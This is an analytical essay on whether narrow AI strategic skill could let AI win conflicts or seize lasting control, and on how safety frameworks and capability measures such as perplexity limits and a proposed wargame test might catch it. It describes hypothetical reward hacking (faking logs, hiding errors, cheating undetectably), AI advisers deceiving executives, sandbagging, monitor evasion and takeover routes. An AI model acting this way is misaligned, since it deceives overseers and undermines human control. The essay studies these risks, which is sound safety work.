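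They expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage because skill at prediction helps less over longer periods. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple one when forecasting the next few days, but for dates far enough ahead neither does better than the seasonal average. Companies and countries are made up of many people, who are also hard to predict.

Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, but chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above, despite earning three times as much. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

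The longest reply to their essay calls this its weakest point. Chief executives are still well above average, experience matters a lot in the job, and companies don't always choose the best person. The scores also cover only the range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside it.

Sotala answers the point about unpredictability better, by noting that expert players can't calculate a win from the first move either, and win by responding better as the game changes. In a game that lasts hundreds of moves, for example, Ataraxos played out only 40 before estimating who was ahead. An AI could be a superior strategist without planning the whole contest in advance, provided it got useful feedback along the way.

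The main reply is that people might create AIs with long-term goals by accident. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it for how well each program seems to work in the first hour. This rewards good software, but also software that hides errors or fakes activity logs. Months later the company discovers some of the faked logs and trains the AI not to do it again. The AI might learn to stop cheating, or it might learn to cheat only in ways that nobody will ever discover, which would require it to care about what happens long after each task is over.

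The same thing could happen through selection alone. Suppose 95% of a company's AI systems pursue only the current task and 5% have long-term goals. The 95% cheat whenever it helps in the short term, and the company catches and removes them, leaving the 5% that behaved well for strategic reasons.

In 2022, the commenter guessed that there was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using roughly the same methods. Another participant objected that companies have strong reasons to prevent it, since an AI that fakes results harms the company using it, and that hiding nearly every trace would be difficult even for a superhuman system. But the people in Barak and Edelman's thought experiment rely on short-term AI for their defence. If the AI advisers learned to deceive the human chief executive, the human-led firm could lose much of the advantage that Barak and Edelman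 attribute to it.

This dispute is about who would end up in control. Barak and Edelman set aside people's use of AI for war and other harmful purposes, though they regard it as a real risk. Even if they are right about long-term planning, a short-term AI that excels at hacking could do a lot of damage.

### Tasks with no clear answer

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their test of open-ended work, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents.

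Bounded contests are among the easiest tasks to verify, because the rules determine who has won. Hacking is also easy to verify, since an attacker either gains control of a computer or doesn't. Taking over a country is open-ended. There is no agreed way to measure progress, and it is uncertain whether an early success will help later. If AI remains better at verifiable tasks than at open-ended ones, we should expect it to become dangerous at hacking well before it becomes dangerous as a political strategist.

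The gap might close. Pruet and colleagues argue that deep learning will solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough data and computing power, and that researchers keep finding ways to measure success at harder problems. But it is easier to imagine a way to measure the success of a research paper or a business plan than the success of an attempt at lasting political control.

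Kapoor and colleagues also expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how quickly AI affects the world. For instance, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly an AI designs it. Such delays would slow an AI that had to work through companies and governments. They offer much less protection against an attack, because an attacker doesn't wait for approval.

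Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people and organisations would mostly remain in control of advanced AI. They still made resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk, and the 2026 essay calls resilience the most neglected defence.

### Few decisive victories

Weisiger doubts that even a perfect intelligence could win wars easily. Competent enemies avoid being predictable by using what game theory calls mixed strategies. Germany's invasion of France in 1940, which looks brilliant in hindsight, was a gamble that could have ended with the Allies cutting off and surrounding the attacking army. An AI might identify the best gamble available, but it couldn't remove the risk.

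Poker supports this argument but also shows its limits. Libratus beat professional players by a wide margin over a long match, even though they used a mixed strategy, but it could easily have lost any single hand. A small advantage on each decision reliably leads to a win only over many decisions, and a war offers few large ones. Superior judgement helps a side that can survive losing several battles much more than one that must win the first.

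Speed has limits too. In Ukraine, each advance in drones has led to countermeasures, from targeted jamming to simple nets. A military that used AI well would keep losing equipment and depend on how fast factories could replace it. Nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on a nuclear power's most important interests.

Pruet and colleagues describe how better planning could produce a sudden advantage. Some moves, for example in military logistics, look attractive but turn out badly several decisions later. If the damage appears only after seven decisions, an enemy who can reliably think only five ahead can't see the trap. Going from planning six decisions ahead to seven could then matter far more than going from three to four. This would work best where events are fairly predictable, since uncertainty makes it hard for either side to look so far ahead.

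Weisiger is discussing countries that use AI against other countries. The deterrence argument applies poorly to an AI acting for itself, because such an AI may have no cities or population to lose. Even an attacker that fails to win can kill millions of people.

### Winning, causing a catastrophe and keeping control

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different claims as one. The requirements increase sharply from one row of the table to the next.

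| Claim about narrow skill | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It can win a particular contest | Suitable practice or data, and limits on what opponents can do | Strong: Go, poker, Stratego and others |
| It can cause a catastrophe | An attack that beats existing defences, access to a target, and a motive | People could already do it; no AI has |
| It can secure lasting control | Surviving retaliation, maintaining supplies, and beating every later challenge | None |

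Lasting control is the hardest goal because it has no end point. An AI that depends on human workers for electricity would endanger itself by destroying the economy, so it may need to be able to rebuild it, as Sotala points out. Weisiger notes that the United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but still couldn't impose the governments it wanted. Even if an AI had only a 1% chance of losing control each year, people would have about a 40% chance of regaining it within 50 years. To keep control, the AI would have to handle challenges that nobody had foreseen when it was trained, which is close to the definition of general intelligence.

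People could also hand over control without a fight. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes how companies might give simple systems more and more responsibility because they are cheaper or better than human workers. An AI could officially remain an adviser but be in charge in practice, if its advice had always been right and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

This route can begin with narrow AI but probably wouldn't end with it. Narrow systems often need a redesign for each new task. Once they have taken over the easy jobs, the remaining work requires more flexibility, which gives companies a growing incentive to build general systems.

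### People who direct narrow systems

A narrow system can be dangerous without general intelligence if the person using it supplies that intelligence. The computer worm Stuxnet physically damaged industrial centrifuges without any understanding of politics. Its creators chose the target and the purpose of the damage.

The same division of labour could work with a much more capable AI. It would break into the networks or design the weapon, while people decided when to act, how to stay hidden and what to do if the enemy responded. They would also supply the motive, which narrow systems lack, and perhaps the money, equipment and legal authority of a large organisation. An AI used this way would need far fewer abilities than one that could act alone, so this danger could arrive much sooner.

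A narrow AI that needs human operators is in some ways easier to oppose than a general one. The operators have to communicate, recruit and buy things, which police and intelligence agencies can watch. They usually fear prison or retaliation. Each can direct only so many systems at once, though a government could employ thousands of operators.

Copying software costs almost nothing. If a dangerous system became widely available, its safety would depend on the values of everyone who had a copy, whereas the safety of nuclear arsenals has depended on the values of a few leaders.

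## Capability thresholds: by domain or by general ability

If a few crucial capabilities are enough for a catastrophe, developers need to notice when a model acquires one. Most safety frameworks list dangerous domains, such as biological weapons, and set a capability threshold for each, meaning a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers also agree on limits based on a measure of general ability.

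### What the frameworks cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one for automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical ability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical level for each. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) also covers harmful manipulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025), which helps companies comply with the AI Act, names four risks and leaves each developer to define the levels.

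The table shortens the wording. The three documents from 2025 may have changed in detail since then.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI, High level | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training, or replaces scarce world-class experts | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Helps groups with modest resources enough to add severe harm | Named |
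| Cyber | No threshold | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Helps with major attacks enough to add severe harm | Named |
| AI research | Replaces all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates a whole research team | Not a separate risk |
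| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Named |
| Loss of control | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | No threshold | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control | Named |
| Strategic skill against people | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | Not a separate risk |

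None of the four has a threshold for strategic skill against human opponents, though some come close. Anthropic's sabotage threshold requires a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity includes a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. Under the EU code, developers should consider long-term planning and strategising when they look for risks. But a model that could beat capable organisations by legal means, such as bargaining and building alliances, might not cross any of the thresholds.

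Some gaps in these policies are deliberate. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that other company policies deal with persuasion and that OpenAI is still studying several more abilities, including long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance in tests. Anthropic intends its policy to cover only its highest-priority catastrophic risks. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone, so a model can cross a threshold without development stopping.

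### A threshold that is hard to measure

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how much judgement these definitions can require. One way to meet it is for AI to compress two years of normal progress into one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year, not 18-fold. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the increase.

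Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had reached its earlier threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the current threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

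Both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about the company's progress. They also show that a list of domains can depend on a general measure, since Anthropic can't tell whether AI progress has doubled without some way to add up progress across many abilities.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way to add up progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and works much like an Elo rating with benchmarks in place of opponents. Each model has an ability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The model's expected score is

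1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 140 should score 50%, one with 150 should score 73%, and one with 160 should score 88%. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the results together, so the index can compare models that took different tests.

The index gives each model only one number, so it reveals little about a model's particular strengths. A simpler index might average 40 tests, two of them in cybersecurity. If a model improved from 50% to 100% on those two and stayed the same on the rest, it could go from harmless to dangerous while its average rose by only 2.5 points.

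Regulators already use computing power as a cruder general measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the code's list of risks applies to such models. However, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. As algorithms improve, models trained within a fixed limit on computing power become more capable.

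### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss would be about 1.39 and its perplexity 4, meaning that on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures. Researchers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

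Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. The essay published OpenAI's own perplexity measurements so that developers could begin to agree on shared standards. Under the proposal, as Kaplan (2026) summarises it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

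In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

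Perplexity is an awkward measure for this purpose because it doesn't compare models with people. Language models have predicted the next token better than people for years, including models that were worse than people at almost everything else. Someone would have to work out separately which loss corresponds to which level of ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

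### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three problems with a limit on loss. The most important is that such a limit does not account for what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the figures, which combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

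| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A safety limit needs an upper bound because it is meant to guarantee that a model is not too capable.

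According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game, because a developer could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. The way a model divides text also affects the result. If the three tokens in the earlier example were a single token, the model would have given it a probability of 1/64. The perplexity would be 64 instead of 4, although the model predicted the text equally well. Measuring loss per character would remove this effect, but developers also use different training and test data, which makes their figures hard to compare.

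The third problem is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

The history of OpenAI's models supports Kaplan's main point for only part of the period. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Loss then improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A limit based on pretraining loss would have missed most of the earlier progress but could have caught the recent progress.

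Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much a limit might slow progress. Open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved on the Epoch index about half as fast as the best open-weight reasoning models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for leading companies, a strict limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, and companies facing a limit would put more effort into other methods.

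Kaplan would add three measurements: a capability score taken after all training (such as the Epoch index), tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Combining one general measure with two specific ones is probably better than relying on either kind alone, but none of the three tests strategic skill.

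### Two ways to miss a danger

A general measure can miss a specialist that is dangerous in one domain but unremarkable elsewhere. Testing by domain can catch that specialist, but it can miss abilities that nobody listed. How often each problem occurs depends on how strongly abilities are correlated across models.

Suppose general ability and some dangerous skill both follow a normal distribution across models, and the skill becomes dangerous at two standard deviations above average. To be cautious, regulators set the limit on general ability lower, at one standard deviation above average. If the correlation between the two is r, models that have just become dangerous will have a mean general ability 2r standard deviations above average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The table gives the chance that such a model falls below the general limit, using correlations from the studies of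 language models as game players.

| Correlation | Where it was observed | Chance that the limit misses the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | GENSTRAT's card games and its six new games combined | 0.2% |
| 0.72 | LMArena's text ranking and GENSTRAT's card games | 26% |
| 0.62 | Chess and Werewolf in Game Arena | 38% |
| 0.16 | Chess and poker in Game Arena | 75% |

These figures treat rank correlations as ordinary correlations and each comes from about ten models, so they are only illustrative. The second row is the most relevant because it compares a broad ranking with skill at strategic games. It suggests that a limit based on general ability would catch most dangerous language models but miss a substantial minority.

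The true risk could be higher. Correlations tend to be lower among leading models of similar ability, which a limit has to tell apart. The correlations were also measured with no limit in place, and a limit would give developers a reason to improve whatever it doesn't measure. The calculation doesn't cover KataGo and Ataraxos, because they can't take most of the tests in a general index. A general-purpose model that calls such a program gains its skill, but the model's own score stays the same.

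If abilities mostly improve together, a model that crosses several listed thresholds has probably improved at unlisted skills too, so the list can serve as a warning about those skills as well. But safeguards are often specific to a domain. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not stop a model from manipulating a company's directors. People may recognize that a model is powerful but still not check the specific ability that matters.

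Lists of capability thresholds can omit known dangers. Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, then added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and another for helping state weapons programmes in 2025, though neither danger was new when it was added. No current framework has a threshold for strategic skill, so if that is one of the crucial capabilities, the lists already omit one. An incomplete list misses the same ability in every model, whereas a general measure is more likely to miss a model that is unusual.

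The two approaches work better together. Developers can use a general measure to decide when to test a model, then use tests in particular domains to decide which safeguards it needs. Anthropic's policy of October 2024, for example, required a full assessment whenever effective computing power had grown fourfold or six months of later improvements had built up. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method, which predicts AI agents' performance from the main component that benchmark scores share. Such forecasts could give developers time to prepare the tests.

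### A test of strategic skill

A test of whether a system can outmanoeuvre a competent organisation must let people change the game but still produce a clear winner. One possible design follows.

A fictional port authority is about to award a ten-year lease on a container terminal, and two shipping companies want it. The contest covers 12 simulated months in 12 working days. The AI runs one company, and managers from a real shipping company run the other. Another 25 people play the port authority, banks, unions, customers, politicians and journalists, each with their own goals. Umpires decide the consequences of moves that nobody foresaw, as they do in military wargames. The AI wins if its company holds the lease at the end and is solvent. If neither company gets the lease, the AI loses.

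The AI's opponents are twenty organisations, each with a team of 15 people who already work together and cover finance, law, sales and security. Unlike Cicero's opponents, they know that an AI runs the rival company. They can win substantial prize money. They may use any AI product already on sale, because a competent organisation would.

Both companies start with the same money, ships and contacts. If the AI does well, it starts a later series with a quarter of the money, to measure how large a disadvantage it can overcome.

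Each organisation plays once, and neither side can restart. The AI starts each match with no memory of the other matches, so one lucky discovery can't decide the whole series.

The managers can do anything a real company could legally do. They can sue, merge with another firm, make a deal with the unions, or persuade the authority to delay the award or change its terms. The AI has the same freedom and can revise its plans, but its developers can't help it during a match.

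The AI has a computer and a generous computing budget, and it can write or call specialist programs, such as one that calculates bids. It can also hire people for work that must be done in person. It may not hack the other company's computers, because cyber ranges already test hacking, so the result is a lower limit on what the AI could do if it combined strategy with hacking.

Before the first match, a team spends two months building the best software it can around the model, because weak preparation can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The testers should also turn off the model's refusals and look for signs that it is underperforming on purpose.

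The number of wins that counts as crossing the threshold has to balance two risks. The table assumes that matches are independent.

| Wins required out of 20 | Chance that a system with a 50% win rate crosses | Chance that a system with an 80% win rate crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2% | 80% |
| 14 | 6% | 91% |
| 13 | 13% | 97% |

Thirteen wins is the best threshold of the three. Requiring 15 would miss a fifth of the systems that beat competent organisations 80% of the time. A lower threshold would occasionally flag a system that is only evenly matched with those organisations, but such a system would already be worrying because its owner could run thousands of copies.

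In 20 further matches, human teams should take the AI's place under the same restrictions. If these teams win far more or far less than half, the position is unfair and the threshold needs to change. A separate series should give organisations a month with a copy of the AI to look for exploits before they play it. If they usually win, the AI has a weakness like KataGo's, but it should still count as having crossed the threshold, because most of its real opponents would have no copy to study.

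A system that wins fewer than 13 matches might still be dangerous in another setting, such as an election or a military crisis, so testers would need several scenarios. Twenty 12-day matches with 40 people each would take 9,600 days of work per scenario, or about $4.8 million at $500 a day, and the matches between human teams would roughly double that. A leading developer could afford this, but not for every small update. It could repeat the test whenever a model scored, say, five points higher on the Epoch index than the last one tested, or gained an important new tool.
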